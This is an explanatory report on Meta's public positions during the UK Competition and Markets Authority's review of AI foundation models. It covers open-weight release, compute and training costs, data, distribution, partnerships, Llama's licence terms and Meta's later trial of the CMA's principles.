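# Meta and the UK competition authority's review of AI foundation models

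## How the CMA gathered evidence, and what is public about Meta's part

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces competition law and much of consumer law. Between May 2023 and April 2024 it reviewed the market for foundation models, which are large AI models, trained on vast amounts of data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Examples include GPT-4, which OpenAI has used in ChatGPT, and the Llama models from Meta, the US company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta lets outsiders download many of its models, so it had a direct interest in whether the CMA would see open release as good for competition.

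Developers build a foundation model in stages. Pre-training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, using hundreds or thousands of gigabytes of data, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning is an optional later stage that uses much less data to improve the model's behaviour or adapt it to a field such as law. Pre-training is by far the more expensive stage, and a firm that can download another developer's weights can skip it and start with fine-tuning.

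The review's initial report, the CMA's *AI Foundation Models* (2023), gives working definitions of open-source and closed-source models. Open-source models are free to use, within the limits of a licence that may rule out commercial use. Developers of closed-source models control access to them, and may offer it only through their own products or a paid interface. The CMA acknowledged that people use "open" and "open-source" in different ways, since a developer may share code, training data, weights or only some of these. For a count based on research by Stanford University, it classed a model as open if anyone could freely access it. Of the 160 models on its list in August 2023, 68 were open, 60 were kept entirely inside the organisations that had built them, and 31 offered partial access, for example through a paid interface. Ten of the 160 were Meta's, and seven of those were open. The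 CMA's technical update report, *AI Foundation Models* (2024), published the following spring, describes a spectrum with commercial and internal models towards one end and models whose weights and training recipes are available to users towards the other.

The CMA gave the title *AI Foundation Models* to nearly every document in the review, so only their dates and descriptions tell them apart.

### The purpose of the review

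In a March 2023 White Paper, the UK government asked regulators to consider how they could support AI innovation in line with five general principles, including safety and fairness. The CMA's response included *AI Foundation Models* (2023), a launch document of 4 May. In it, Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, and Marcus Bokkerink, its chair, asked how the markets for foundation models and their use might evolve, what opportunities and risks would follow for competition and consumers, and which principles could best guide development.

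The CMA's review had three themes: competition among model developers, the models' effect on other markets such as search and office software, and consumer protection. The CMA left out several subjects that it thought other authorities or the government were better placed to address. These included artificial general intelligence, effects on jobs, copyright, data protection and detailed study of chip supply.

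The CMA conducted a market review, in which it accused no firm of breaking the law and did not define any market in the legal sense. It planned to use the findings to advise the government, guide businesses and decide whether any issue needed further work. The CMA's binding powers come from enforcement against anti-competitive conduct, merger control and formal market investigations, not from reviews like this one. Hayter (2023), a senior director at the CMA, told a House of Lords committee that 15 to 20 people had contributed to the first phase, equivalent to about ten full-time staff over four months.

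The review produced what Hayter called "guiding principles", which no firm had to obey. They still mattered to a company of Meta's size because Parliament was then considering a bill to let the CMA set conduct rules for the most powerful digital firms. The CMA said the principles would inform its approach once it had those powers.

### Two rounds of evidence

The CMA took submissions by email until 2 June 2023, which gave interested parties about four weeks. It also planned to study existing research, hold bilateral meetings and send short information requests to selected organisations. The intended recipients of these requests included industry labs that develop foundation models, suppliers of data and computing power, customers, investors and academics.

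The CMA had engaged with over 70 stakeholders by the time it published its initial report on 18 September 2023. Its account of the method lists them only by category: model developers, businesses that deploy models, consumer and industry organisations, and academics.

The CMA then took its proposals back to the market. According to the CMA, the second round included:

- meetings with over 30 stakeholders about the initial report and the proposed principles, with further presentations to trade and industry bodies;
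- a workshop with 45 attendees from civil society and universities;
- discussions in the United States with developers, deployers and civil society groups, and continuing contact with regulators and governments;
- a final round with about 20 stakeholders in 2024, on market developments and the experience of consumers.

Nobody can add these figures into a total, because the same organisation may have taken part more than once.

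The CMA closed the review with two papers. *AI Foundation Models* (2024), a short update paper published on 11 April, confirmed the final principles and set out three risks to competition, which concern critical inputs, the market power of incumbents, and partnerships. The technical update report followed on 16 April with stakeholder feedback and a longer discussion of each principle.

### From seven principles to six

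The CMA proposed seven principles in September 2023 and confirmed six in April 2024.

| Proposed principle | What it called for | In the final list |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Developers and deployers answer for the outputs that consumers receive | Yes |
| Access | Continuing access to key inputs, without unnecessary restrictions | Yes |
| Diversity | A lasting variety of business models, both open and closed | Yes |
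| Choice | Enough options for businesses to decide how to use foundation models | Yes, merged with flexibility |
| Flexibility | Freedom to switch between models or use several | No, merged into choice |
| Fair dealing | No anti-competitive conduct, such as unfair self-preferencing, tying or bundling | Yes |
| Transparency | Information for consumers and businesses about risks and limitations | Yes |

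Merging the choice and flexibility principles changed little of substance. Choice concerned the options a business has when deciding how to use a model, and flexibility concerned its freedom to change its mind later. A business that cannot switch has little choice after its first purchase, so a single principle can cover both. Diversity is the principle closest to Meta's interests, because the CMA has included open business models in its wording from the start.

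### What documents Meta's participation

No response from Meta to the review appears to be public, and the CMA's published account of its evidence-gathering does not name Meta as a participant. The closest evidence of Meta's involvement is a CMA press notice of 18 September 2023, *Proposed principles to guide competitive AI markets and protect consumers*. In its notes to editors, the CMA listed those to whom it "will speak" in the second round, including leading developers "such as Google, Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic". The notice does not establish that the CMA went on to meet Meta, or show whether Meta was among the 70 or more stakeholders in the first round. When the CMA described the second round in April 2024, it mentioned talks with developers but did not name them.

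The CMA's official case page, *AI Foundation Models* (2023), lists the authority's launch document, reports, press notices and a speech by Cardell, but no written response from any company. A general web search also finds no response from Meta.

The gap in the public record probably has more to do with the CMA's publication policy than with Meta. At the launch, the CMA said it did not intend to publish summaries of the evidence on its website, though it might include such information in its report. By contrast, the government's publications site carries Meta's response to a consultation on a proposed investigation into mobile browsers and cloud gaming (Meta, 2022) and its comments on guidance for the UK's new digital markets regime. Respondents to the foundation model review could also publish their own submissions. Nuthi and Castro (2023) did so for the Center for Data Innovation, a think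 tank, in *Comments to the Competition and Markets Authority on AI Foundation Models*.

A freedom of information request could also settle whether Meta took part, even if the CMA withheld the content of any response. The CMA warned respondents that, unless an exemption applied, it might disclose both the information they provided and the fact that they had provided it. The case page carries no such release, but public bodies often publish these separately, so this is only weak evidence that none exists.

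Meta probably contributed. The CMA counted it among the larger developers and named it in its plans, and Meta fitted the description of the labs that the CMA meant to approach. But what Meta may have told the CMA is not known, so any arguments it made can't be compared with the CMA's findings. Meta's *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025) doesn't supply this information, because it covers the company's own trial of the principles and came out ten months after the review's last paper.

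### Reading the CMA's unnamed evidence

The initial report often cites views without naming who held them. The CMA attributes them to "one stakeholder" or "a third party", or writes only that "we have heard" a concern. It had told respondents that it would redact, summarise or aggregate information where appropriate, to protect legitimate interests. The law also requires it to consider leaving out commercial information if publication might significantly harm a business. In the chapters on the technology, competition and consumer protection, the CMA does not attribute any of the evidence it received to Meta by name.

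Some of the unnamed evidence may have come from Meta. One developer told the CMA that it had tried releasing models only under research or non-commercial licences. It found that accidental leaks had the side benefit of more public scrutiny, and it now favoured more open release so that it could gain from the improvements open-source communities make. This resembles Meta's experience with LLaMA, its first model of that name. Meta licensed LLaMA for research only, as the CMA notes elsewhere in the initial report, and the model's weights leaked online in March 2023. Linking the evidence to Meta is still a guess, and could attribute another company's opinion to it, because the CMA withheld the developer's name and Meta was not the only developer to restrict commercial use.

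The arguments don't reliably show who made them either. A "market participant" questioned the importance of economies of scale and feedback effects because some providers of open-source models may lack these advantages and still compete effectively with closed ones. Meta might well make this argument, but so might a start-up promoting an open model, or a large closed developer that wants to persuade a regulator that its lead is fragile.

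The CMA's descriptions of its sources can also mislead. It heard from "one company with a large user base" that the value of user feedback had not yet shown diminishing returns. That company could be Meta, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI. The CMA also heard from a "prominent contributor" to open-source models. This contributor intended to stop developing foundation models after releasing several smaller ones. The description would fit Meta, but the plan is hard to reconcile with Meta's release of Llama 2 only two months before the initial report.

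The safe course is to attribute such a statement as the CMA does, to one developer or one market participant, and to attribute a view to Meta only where a document carries Meta's name.

Meta appears in the footnotes of the initial report because the CMA drew on public information as well as what stakeholders told it directly. The report cites Meta's announcement of Llama 2, the model's licence terms and a company post about Meta's own AI chip. It also cites a *Financial Times* article by Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, as evidence that Meta practises red teaming, in which experts deliberately try to make a model fail. Anyone may quote these as Meta's public statements, citing the original post, licence or article, but the CMA's use of them is not evidence that Meta made a submission to the review.

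## Meta's argument that open models increase competition

While the CMA's review was under way, Meta argued publicly that open models are good for competition. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president and its deputy chief privacy officer for policy, made this argument on 14 November 2023 to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models, the foundation models that process and generate text (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Meta (2024) gave a fuller version the following March, in its response to a consultation on open models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency. Meta addressed neither statement to the CMA.

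Meta also sent written evidence to the Lords committee, which lists it as LLM0093 in its report *Large language models and generative AI* (House of Lords, 2024). In the passage where the committee weighs open models against closed ones, it cites written evidence from Microsoft, Google and others, but none from Meta.

Meta argues that few firms can afford to train a large model, so a developer that releases its model's weights lets many others enter the market. Meta says these firms then offer their own products, improve the model and expose its faults.

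### Lower entry costs and more suppliers

Sherman told the Communications and Digital Committee that if building and deploying a large language model takes a large data centre, very few companies will have the chance to do it. In its NTIA response, Meta cited estimates that training the next generation of these models would cost more than $1 billion within a few years, an expense that a firm avoids by downloading the weights of an existing model.

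Customers can sometimes adapt a closed model through the developer's paid interface. Meta argued that having the weights is better because fine-tuning then costs less, allows more changes and leaves the customer in control of its data. It gave the example of medical models such as Meditron, which clinicians can run locally without sending patient data to an outside supplier.

The CMA heard much the same from businesses. According to its technical update report, some firms may experiment with a closed model because it is ready to use, then switch to an open one for the finished product, either to save money or in case a developer withdraws the model they rely on. The CMA also noted that paid interfaces offer limited flexibility and leave businesses reliant on another company. This supports the first step of Meta's argument well, at least for firms with the skills to run a model themselves.

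Sherman cited the original LLaMA as an example of outside developers improving a model after its release. He said it needed very significant computing capacity to build and use, but outside developers had since made it possible to run it on a laptop. "That is not something we did," he told the committee. Lower running costs further increase the number of possible entrants, because a small business or a university group can work with the model on equipment it already owns.

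Neither Sherman nor the NTIA response gives figures for how many new suppliers had entered the market this way. Meta referred to a "groundswell of enthusiasm" among small US businesses, which is weak evidence of competition. The CMA's examples are more useful. Abacus.AI, a US company, fine-tuned the open model Qwen-72B to make Smaug-72B, which it claimed outperformed both Qwen-72B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Microsoft made a specialist mathematics model, Orca-Math, from an open model by the French company Mistral. So firms did turn released weights into new products, though Microsoft could have entered the market without them.

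The CMA drew on Stanford's research again to count newer models. Developers released over 120 foundation models between September 2023 and March 2024, of which 52 were open and 21 were closed or limited. Those two groups make up only about 60% of the total, so the ratio of more than two to one between them may not hold across the whole market. The count also gives a little-used research model the same weight as GPT-4. It does show that businesses had plenty of open models to choose from, and the CMA called these models "an important force for competition and innovation".

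The pressure that open models put on the leading developers depends on how good the models are. Meta told the NTIA that open and closed models were converging in performance, and that open models would match and exceed closed ones. It gave the example of Llama 2 beating GPT-3 on many benchmarks. But OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, three years before Llama 2, and had since replaced it with much stronger models. The House of Lords committee found that open models lagged behind the most advanced closed ones on broad sets of tests, although some small open models did well on narrower ones.

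Meta's argument was stronger for everyday uses than for the most demanding ones. Stakeholders told the CMA that many applications do not need the full capability of the largest models. A cheap open model can compete with a better closed one for those applications, but it does much less to restrain the price of a model that no open developer can match.

### What the CMA wanted from open models

The CMA's diversity principle includes open models without ranking them above closed ones. The CMA reasoned that businesses have different needs, so a lasting range of models and ways of obtaining them would allow more firms to use the technology and offer consumers more services. If that range narrowed, development could become concentrated in a few firms and innovation could slow. The CMA said open models can play a "crucial role" in supporting competition, but a market with only open models would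 also fall short of its principle.

Meta went further in its general claims, telling the NTIA that an open approach leads to "better, safer products, faster innovation, and a larger market". It was more cautious about what developers should do. Sherman said that Meta was "not dogmatic" about open source and recommended thinking of release as a continuum. Unnamed stakeholders likewise urged the CMA not to treat open and closed as a binary choice. By then this view was common in the industry, held by Microsoft and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face among others.

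### Outside scrutiny and the dispute over safety

Meta's argument also relies on what outsiders can learn from a released model. Sherman told the Communications and Digital Committee that governments, researchers and other companies can study how an open model works, and that the core technology of the internet is considered secure because it is open source. Meta later said it had tracked dozens of improvements, requests and bugs that developers had reported since Llama 2's release, and had used them in work on its next models.

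Being able to test a model matters for competition as well as safety, because a business that can do so relies less on developers' claims when it compares suppliers. The CMA thought that firms might come to compete on accountability, and gave the example of a developer choosing an open model with documented training data to avoid infringing intellectual property. Llama 2 would not have suited that developer. Meta told the NTIA that, because of the risk to privacy, it did not make its training datasets widely available with weights released under its commercial licences.

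In its NTIA response, Meta conceded that a developer can't patch an open model as it would ordinary software, and that someone with enough skill and resources may be able to remove the safeguards. It argued that closed models also have weaknesses, because attackers who find a fault in one are unlikely to report it, and if the weights leak, only the developer has the information needed to limit the harm.

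The CMA's technical update report contains both sides of this dispute, without names:

- One developer said that the makers of closed models can build in safety systems at several layers and monitor for harm. With an open model, people with bad intentions can more easily remove the safeguards or fine-tune the model for harmful uses, and nobody can monitor what they run on their own hardware.
- Another stakeholder accepted that developers cannot directly monitor the use of open models, but said that publishing documentation exposes them to greater outside scrutiny. Users can then understand a model better and report bad outputs, which helps the developer to improve later versions.
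- One stakeholder said that open release might ease concerns about transparency, since the developer may publish the code, weights, a model card (a summary of a model's properties and limits) and a "responsible use guide".

The last phrase suggests that Meta was the source, because Meta had published a Responsible Use Guide with its Llama models, but anyone thinking of Llama could have used the same words.

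The CMA concluded that both open and closed models carry risks and need effective technical and policy measures to reduce them, and it did not favour either. Meta had made a similar request to the NTIA, urging the US government to focus on the responsible deployment of all models, whether or not developers release the weights. The developer's point about monitoring is still valid, because outside scrutiny can reveal a fault without giving anyone the means to correct every copy.

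### Rules that only large firms could afford

Sherman disagreed most clearly with Microsoft over regulation. Owen Larter, a director of public policy at Microsoft who appeared beside him, wanted governments to license developers of highly capable future models and operators of the supercomputers that train them. Sherman replied that companies the size of Microsoft or Meta could cope with advance approval, but that smaller ones could not bear the overhead. He said licensing "has the effect of limiting competition".

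He preferred a system in which developers assess their own models against agreed standards and document the results before release. A regulator could then inspect the work. Baroness Harding, a committee member, compared this to auditing company accounts, which follow a standard form but do not need government approval, and Sherman agreed.

The House of Lords committee took up part of this concern. It recommended that the government make market competition an explicit policy objective and ensure that regulation does not stifle "low-risk open access model providers". Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a developer of open models, had wanted the objective to cover "open innovation" as well. The committee recommended only competition, and added that this did not mean favouring open models over closed ones or the reverse.

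In April 2024, the CMA fully endorsed the committee's recommendation on competition. It warned that rules could have a chilling effect if they were so burdensome that only larger firms could comply. Stakeholders had also told it that disproportionate regulation might threaten open models in particular, and the CMA said that the system of governance should not place a disproportionate burden on open models.

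Meta's public position and the CMA's findings are closest on this point. The CMA may have reached its view without being persuaded by Meta, since Stability AI and others were making similar arguments, and competition authorities often worry about rules that keep out new firms. Meta was also defending its own interests. It could easily afford compliance, but strict controls on releasing weights would have restricted its strategy.

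### Meta's commercial reasons

Meta's representatives said that the company also benefits from releasing open models. Sherman told the Lords that Meta's support for open source was "not only altruistic", because the company gains when a wider community improves the technology. He also said that people use Meta's services more when they have better tools for creating things to share. In an interview about Llama 2 with the US broadcaster NPR, Nick Clegg said "We're not a charity" and described a "flywheel of innovation" whose results Meta could build into its own products. Chris Yiu, a director of public policy at Meta, told the technology publication Computing that more collaboration and scrutiny would be good for the company as well as for start-ups.

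Meta's commercial motives make its open-model policy easier to believe. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses little when another firm runs Llama without paying, and it benefits if that firm finds a cheaper way to run the model. A company that sells access to its models would lose much more by giving them away.

The same motives also make the policy conditional. In its NTIA response, Meta said that it might not make business sense for a developer to release a model "at first, or even at all", given the cost of training. A start-up that builds on Llama therefore relies on Meta continuing to see a commercial reason to release its models.

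### Whether Llama is open source

Meta called Llama 2 open source, but the model's licence has restrictions that ordinary open-source licences do not have. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out had to ask Meta for a separate licence, which it could refuse. Users also had to accept a policy that prohibited, among other things, illegal activities, activities that risk death or bodily harm, and deliberate deception. The licence also barred them from using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve other large language models.

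Amanda Brock, the chief executive of OpenUK, a non-profit body for the UK's open technology sector, disagreed that Llama 2 was open source. In Computer Weekly's *Risks of opening up AI* (2023), she said that the limit on user numbers meant it could not "be used by anyone for any purpose". OpenUK (2023) had nevertheless welcomed the model on the day of its release and signed a joint statement supporting Meta's "open innovation approach".

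Meta answered that "open source" has a specific meaning for traditional software but a less clear one for AI, where a developer may release some components and withhold others. It cited Stefano Maffulli, head of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software. Maffulli had acknowledged that existing licences might not meet certain needs of AI models. Meta said it used "open" to mean responsibly making models and their weights publicly available for research and commercial use.

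Meta's answer is reasonable on the question of how much a developer must publish, since other software has no exact equivalent of training data or weights. It does not address Brock's objection, because a rule about who may use a product means the same thing for a model as for any other software.

Llama's licence terms matter more for competition than whether the model is called open. The user limit does not affect start-ups, so it does little to weaken Meta's argument about entry costs. It applies to a few very large companies, which are also best placed to use Llama to compete with Meta in its main markets. The clause on improving other models is a greater problem for new entrants, because it prevents a small developer from using Llama's outputs to train an independent rival. The CMA mentioned in its technical update report that some open models have restrictions based on user numbers,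 but did not analyse how they affect competition.

### Dependence on large developers and the risk of later closure

Meta's argument about cost complicates its claim that open models increase competition, because if only a few firms can afford to train the best models, everyone who builds on released weights depends on one of those few. The CMA made this point in its technical update report, saying that many of the most capable open models came from some of the best-funded firms. It named Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as examples from large technology companies. Mistral was smaller but had raised substantial funding.

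One reply is that some open models came from outside the largest companies. OLMo, for example, came from AI2, a non-profit research institute, and its developers claimed it was better than the smallest version of Llama 2. Another is that a firm that has downloaded a model depends less on the developer than one that rents access, because it can keep running its copy whatever the developer does next. But the copy goes out of date, and if rivals keep improving and no new open model appears, the firm must pay for a closed one or fall behind.

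The CMA described the danger of "open first, closed later", in which a developer attracts users with free models, then keeps its newer ones closed once those users would find it hard to leave. The US Federal Trade Commission had discussed this pattern in 2023. One stakeholder told the CMA that open-source development relies on large technology companies continuing to make it available. The CMA gave Mistral as an example, which released its first models openly in 2023 and put newer ones under paid commercial licences in 2024.

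Meta had never promised to release everything. Sherman told the Lords that it had kept back a voice generation system, and the NTIA response lists two more cases. Meta gave only a small group of researchers access to Audiobox, an audio model, citing concerns about impersonation, and it did not release a model that reconstructs images from brain activity. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether a developer had closed a model to prevent misuse or to exploit customers who have come to rely on it, since the developer can give safety as its reason in either case.

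Meta's later decisions showed that the risk was real. It released the weights of two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, in April 2025. That July, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights, though it said it hoped to open future versions.

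Businesses that had built on Llama could keep the models they had, but could no longer count on getting Meta's newest models on the same terms. The CMA had said it would be concerned if the market failed to sustain a variety of models and ways of releasing them. But its principles are voluntary, and one company's decision to close a model does not necessarily reduce that variety if other developers keep releasing good ones.

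## Access to compute, data and partners

A firm that builds on Llama still needs chips to run it, data to adapt it and a way to reach customers. The CMA's main worries in April 2024 concerned who controls these things. In the CMA's *AI Foundation Models Update paper* (2024), it set out three linked risks:

1. Firms that control inputs such as compute, data or expertise may restrict access to them to shield themselves from competition.
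2. Firms that are already powerful in consumer or business markets may use that position to distort people's choice of AI services.
3. Partnerships between key firms may reinforce or extend market power from one stage of supply to another.

The CMA grouped Meta with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple as large firms active at several stages, "to varying degrees". It thought such firms might be able to shape the market in their own interests because they control inputs or access to users, and might have an incentive to do so because AI threatens their existing businesses.

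In a note by France for the OECD's *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), the French competition authority described Meta, Amazon, Apple and Nvidia as present only at certain layers of the chain, and Google's parent company and Microsoft as present across all of it.

### Compute

Most developers rent compute from cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The CMA said that only a handful of firms, including Meta, could rely on their own compute. According to the CMA's initial report, Meta trained the largest LLaMA model on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips over 21 days. Meta was also developing its own AI chip but still depended on Nvidia for this work.

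In January 2024 Meta announced that it aimed to have computing power equivalent to 600,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of the year, a figure the CMA quoted in its technical update report. That is almost 300 times the number of chips Meta used for LLaMA, and each H100 is faster than the A100s used then. Meta has since committed $600 billion to expanding AI data centres in the United States, according to Digital Watch's *Meta faces backlash over open source AI claims*.

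The first risk the CMA identified is that a firm will withhold an input, and Meta had little compute to withhold because it did not run a public cloud service. The CMA's planned work on this risk covered cloud services, AI chips and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and none of it was directed at Meta. Meta's chip purchases could still affect smaller developers when chips were scarce. The CMA cited a report by the technology site Tom's Hardware that linked Nvidia's sales of about half a million H100s in one quarter of 2023 to demand from Meta. Buyers were waiting up to a year for the chips.

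The initial report also quotes estimates of training costs. Meta's largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, needed about $4 million of compute. Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia with 530 billion parameters, needed about $100 million, and OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million developing GPT-4. These figures are rough. For example, the CMA quotes only $10 million for Google's PaLM, which is about the same size as Megatron-Turing NLG.

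### What open weights save

A developer that releases a model, as Meta did with Llama 2, spares others the cost of pre-training it. In its technical paper on Llama 2, Meta reported that pre-training the 70-billion-parameter version took 1,720,320 A100 chip-hours, equivalent to running 2,048 chips for 35 days.

The CMA's figures for LLaMA are 2,048 chips running for 21 days, or about 1.03 million chip-hours, at a cost of $4 million. That implies about $3.90 per chip-hour. At that rate, pre-training the largest Llama 2 model would cost about $6.7 million, excluding staff, data, failed experiments and the later fine-tuning for conversation.

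Anyone who downloads the weights avoids this expense but still has to run the model on chips with enough memory to hold them. At two bytes per parameter, 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB, which requires two A100 chips with 80 GB each. Storing each parameter in half a byte reduces this to 35 GB, which fits on one chip, but the lower precision may make the model's answers slightly worse. Both set-ups also need some spare memory for the text the model is processing.

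| Task | Compute needed | Approximate cost at $3.90 per chip-hour | Do the released weights remove the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training Llama 2 70B | 1,720,320 chip-hours | $6.7 million | Yes |
| Running one copy for a year at two bytes per parameter | 17,520 chip-hours | $68,000 | No |
| Running one copy for a year at half a byte per parameter | 8,760 chip-hours | $34,000 | No |
| Pre-training an independent rival with the same amount of compute | 1,720,320 chip-hours | $6.7 million | No |

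A small business could afford to run one copy of the model, but a popular service needs many. Running about 98 copies for a year, at two bytes per parameter, would use as many chip-hours as pre-training the model did. The CMA noted that serving a model at scale can take large clusters of chips, and that firms with their own infrastructure, or with close ties to firms that have it, probably pay less for this.

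Adapting a released model can be very cheap. The CMA gave three examples of models that researchers had fine-tuned from LLaMA: Koala for $100, Vicuna-13B for $300 and Alpaca for $600.

Meta's release of Llama removed the largest initial cost for firms that wanted to use a model, but did little for firms that wanted to replace Meta as a developer, because they would still have to pay for their own pre-training. Few of the firms that downloaded Llama would have spent $6.7 million on training, so most of them gained access to a model they would otherwise have had to rent or do without.

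### Data and staff

Meta's user content gives it more control over data than over compute. The CMA noted Mark Zuckerberg's public statement that Meta's publicly shared images and videos were estimated to be larger than Common Crawl, a vast free archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The comparison is a weak guide to usefulness, since images and video take up far more space than text. But other developers can download Common Crawl and have no equivalent right to Meta's collection.

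Meta did not need proprietary data to build a competitive language model. It said it had pre-trained Llama 2 on publicly available online data, and the CMA found no single source of data that developers regarded as a "must-have". Some stakeholders thought firms in data-rich markets might have an advantage, while another considered such data less important for tasks like summarising. The CMA had also said in its initial report that the value of proprietary data might depend on privacy and intellectual property protections.

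This could change if courts or regulators restricted the use of data scraped from the web. The CMA thought that such limits might benefit firms that already hold large amounts of data or can afford to license it, and Meta is in both groups. A rule meant to protect authors or users could therefore strengthen Meta's position against start-ups.

Compute also helps a firm recruit. One stakeholder told the CMA that top engineers choose employers for their resources, so a firm without enough chips may also lack expertise. Zuckerberg gave a related reason for Meta's stated goal of artificial general intelligence, saying that many of the best researchers "want to work on the more ambitious problems".

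### Routes to users

The second risk applies to Meta most directly, because people already use its apps every day. By April 2024 it had added chatbots and an image generator to Messenger, WhatsApp and Instagram, then only in the United States, and had added AI to its Ray-Ban smart glasses. The CMA accepted that such integration can bring innovation and efficiency. But it worried that firms controlling important routes to market could favour their own AI services, for example through pre-installation or technical bundling, and so make it harder for rivals to reach users.

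The CMA illustrated this risk with Microsoft's Copilot and Google's search engine rather than Meta. It listed mobile ecosystems, search and productivity software, but not messaging, as examples of areas it might investigate under its new powers.

In December 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta's policy on rival AI assistants in WhatsApp. In the Commission's *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026), Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, said the Commission was considering urgent measures to preserve competitors' access during the investigation. Meta then replaced its ban on rival assistants with charges. According to European Interest's *European Commission keeps measures over Meta's antitrust breach*, Ribera said that charges with a similar effect to the ban did not change the Commission's preliminary view that Meta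 appeared to be abusing a dominant position.

A preliminary view is not a finding that Meta broke the law, and the case concerns conduct after the CMA's review. But the case closely matches the second risk the CMA identified. It also shows a limit to how much open models can help competition, because a start-up can run Llama on its own servers and still be unable to offer its assistant on WhatsApp.

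Meta relied partly on competitors to supply Llama 2 to businesses, distributing it through Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure, Google's Vertex AI and IBM's watsonx. The CMA warned that these platforms might in time give their owners control over distribution. Meta has some protection because developers can also get the model's weights from open platforms such as Hugging Face.

### Partnerships

The CMA identified more than 90 partnerships formed since 2019 that involved Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. Their partners were model developers, firms that put models into products, and suppliers of data or developer tools. In its text, the CMA gave only a combined total for the six firms, with no separate figure for Meta.

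The CMA counted a relationship as a partnership if either firm had publicly called it a "partnership" or "collaboration". It also included cash investments, with or without a partnership, and deals that the firms had announced but not completed. Most of the arrangements did not appear to involve buying a stake of 50% or more.

The CMA gave three examples that involve Meta:

- Shutterstock, an image library, gave Meta access to data.
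- Microsoft offered Llama 2 to customers through Azure and Windows.
- Hugging Face and the French cloud company Scaleway joined Meta in a programme for AI start-ups.

The total number of partnerships includes both a photo library's data deal and Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI, so it measures how often these firms work together but not how much market power they gain. The CMA acknowledged that partnerships can help competition and may be essential to an independent developer's success, and that each needs individual assessment. It said it would be more concerned if a partner had power over a key input or over a market where the model might be used, if the models were highly capable, or if one firm gained influence over the other's decisions.

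By those tests, Meta's three examples look less troubling than a cloud provider's investment in a leading developer. Microsoft has power over compute and office software, but Meta also offered Llama 2 through Microsoft's main cloud rivals. The Shutterstock deal would matter more if it were exclusive, since the CMA had heard concerns that large firms could get data on terms unavailable to smaller ones.

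### What Meta said to others

Meta told the House of Lords and the NTIA that the high cost of compute was a reason for open release. The CMA cited a *Fortune* article that included Zuckerberg's remarks about data and explained why he thought Meta would beat Google at AI. The two positions are compatible, but Zuckerberg's remarks support the CMA's view that large firms start with an advantage.

Meta has also spoken against concentration in general terms, writing that competition ensures that power "isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". It made this statement on a public page about its trial of the CMA's principles, *Open Loop's policy prototyping program in the United Kingdom*, not in evidence to the review.

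In a separate consultation, Meta did comment on the digital markets powers that the CMA was considering using against the first two risks. It asked for more detail on how the CMA would decide which firms to designate for special rules, what evidence it would need and how it would group their "digital activities". The last question matters to Meta because its AI assistant is built into several apps, and the CMA could treat the assistant as part of a messaging service or as a separate activity.

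Other competition authorities were examining AI too. Meta's submission to the Australian competition authority's inquiry into digital platforms addressed four of the areas in the regulator's issues paper. The European Commission invited contributions on generative AI in January 2024 and described the results in *Commission publishes policy brief on competition in generative AI and virtual worlds* (2024). These facts do not show what Meta told either authority about compute, or how much it said. Trade bodies and think tanks also responded to the Commission, but their arguments cannot be taken as Meta's.

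### Was the CMA too worried or too hesitant?

One of those trade bodies was the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology companies, including Meta. Its European branch told the Commission in *Competition in Generative AI* (2024) that the market was dynamic, with varied business models and many new entrants. But it also drew attention to partnerships between large cloud providers and AI start-ups, an issue close to the CMA's third risk.

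The association later commissioned *Prompt (market) response* (2025) from RBB, an economics consultancy. The report found no current evidence that large firms were likely to use data, compute and distribution to entrench their positions. If the report is right, the CMA gave too much weight to concentration. But the CMA had described risks, not an existing monopoly, and had reported rapid innovation and intense competition. RBB also published its findings six months before the Commission opened the WhatsApp case.

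Others thought concentration was already well advanced. A civil-society submission to the Commission, published by the AI Now Institute (2024), argued that the largest cloud companies dominated the compute needed for training and were drawing the rest of the industry towards them. On this view, the CMA was too hesitant. It suspected that firms had structured some partnerships to avoid merger control, but it urged firms to follow voluntary principles, promised closer monitoring and had not decided which digital activities to investigate first.

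The CMA had some reason to wait, because Parliament had not yet passed the bill that would give it stronger powers. Its existing merger powers proved of limited use against partnerships. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, which it had singled out as an example, did not qualify for a merger investigation.

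## Meta's trial of the CMA's principles with 14 organisations

In September 2024, while the CMA was still examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, Meta began testing the CMA's principles with UK organisations. It used Open Loop, its programme for trying out laws and guidance with companies and experts. Meta wanted to know whether the principles were "clear, implementable and effective". Open Loop published the results in February 2025. The results are Meta's most detailed known public response to the principles, but they were not a submission to the CMA's review.

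### How Meta and Accenture ran the trial

Meta designed the programme and ran it with Accenture, a consultancy. The 14 participants were already using foundation models. They ranged from start-ups to multinationals, in fields such as banking, insurance, health and media, and included North Yorkshire Council.

A lead at each organisation completed a 20-question survey, and researchers then interviewed its representatives for an hour about the answers. A separate group of 16 experts commented on the research plan and later on the draft findings and recommendations. The experts included Amanda Brock of OpenUK, who had disputed Meta's description of Llama 2 as open source. Participants and experts also met officials from the CMA and other government bodies at a roundtable at the Royal Society in London.

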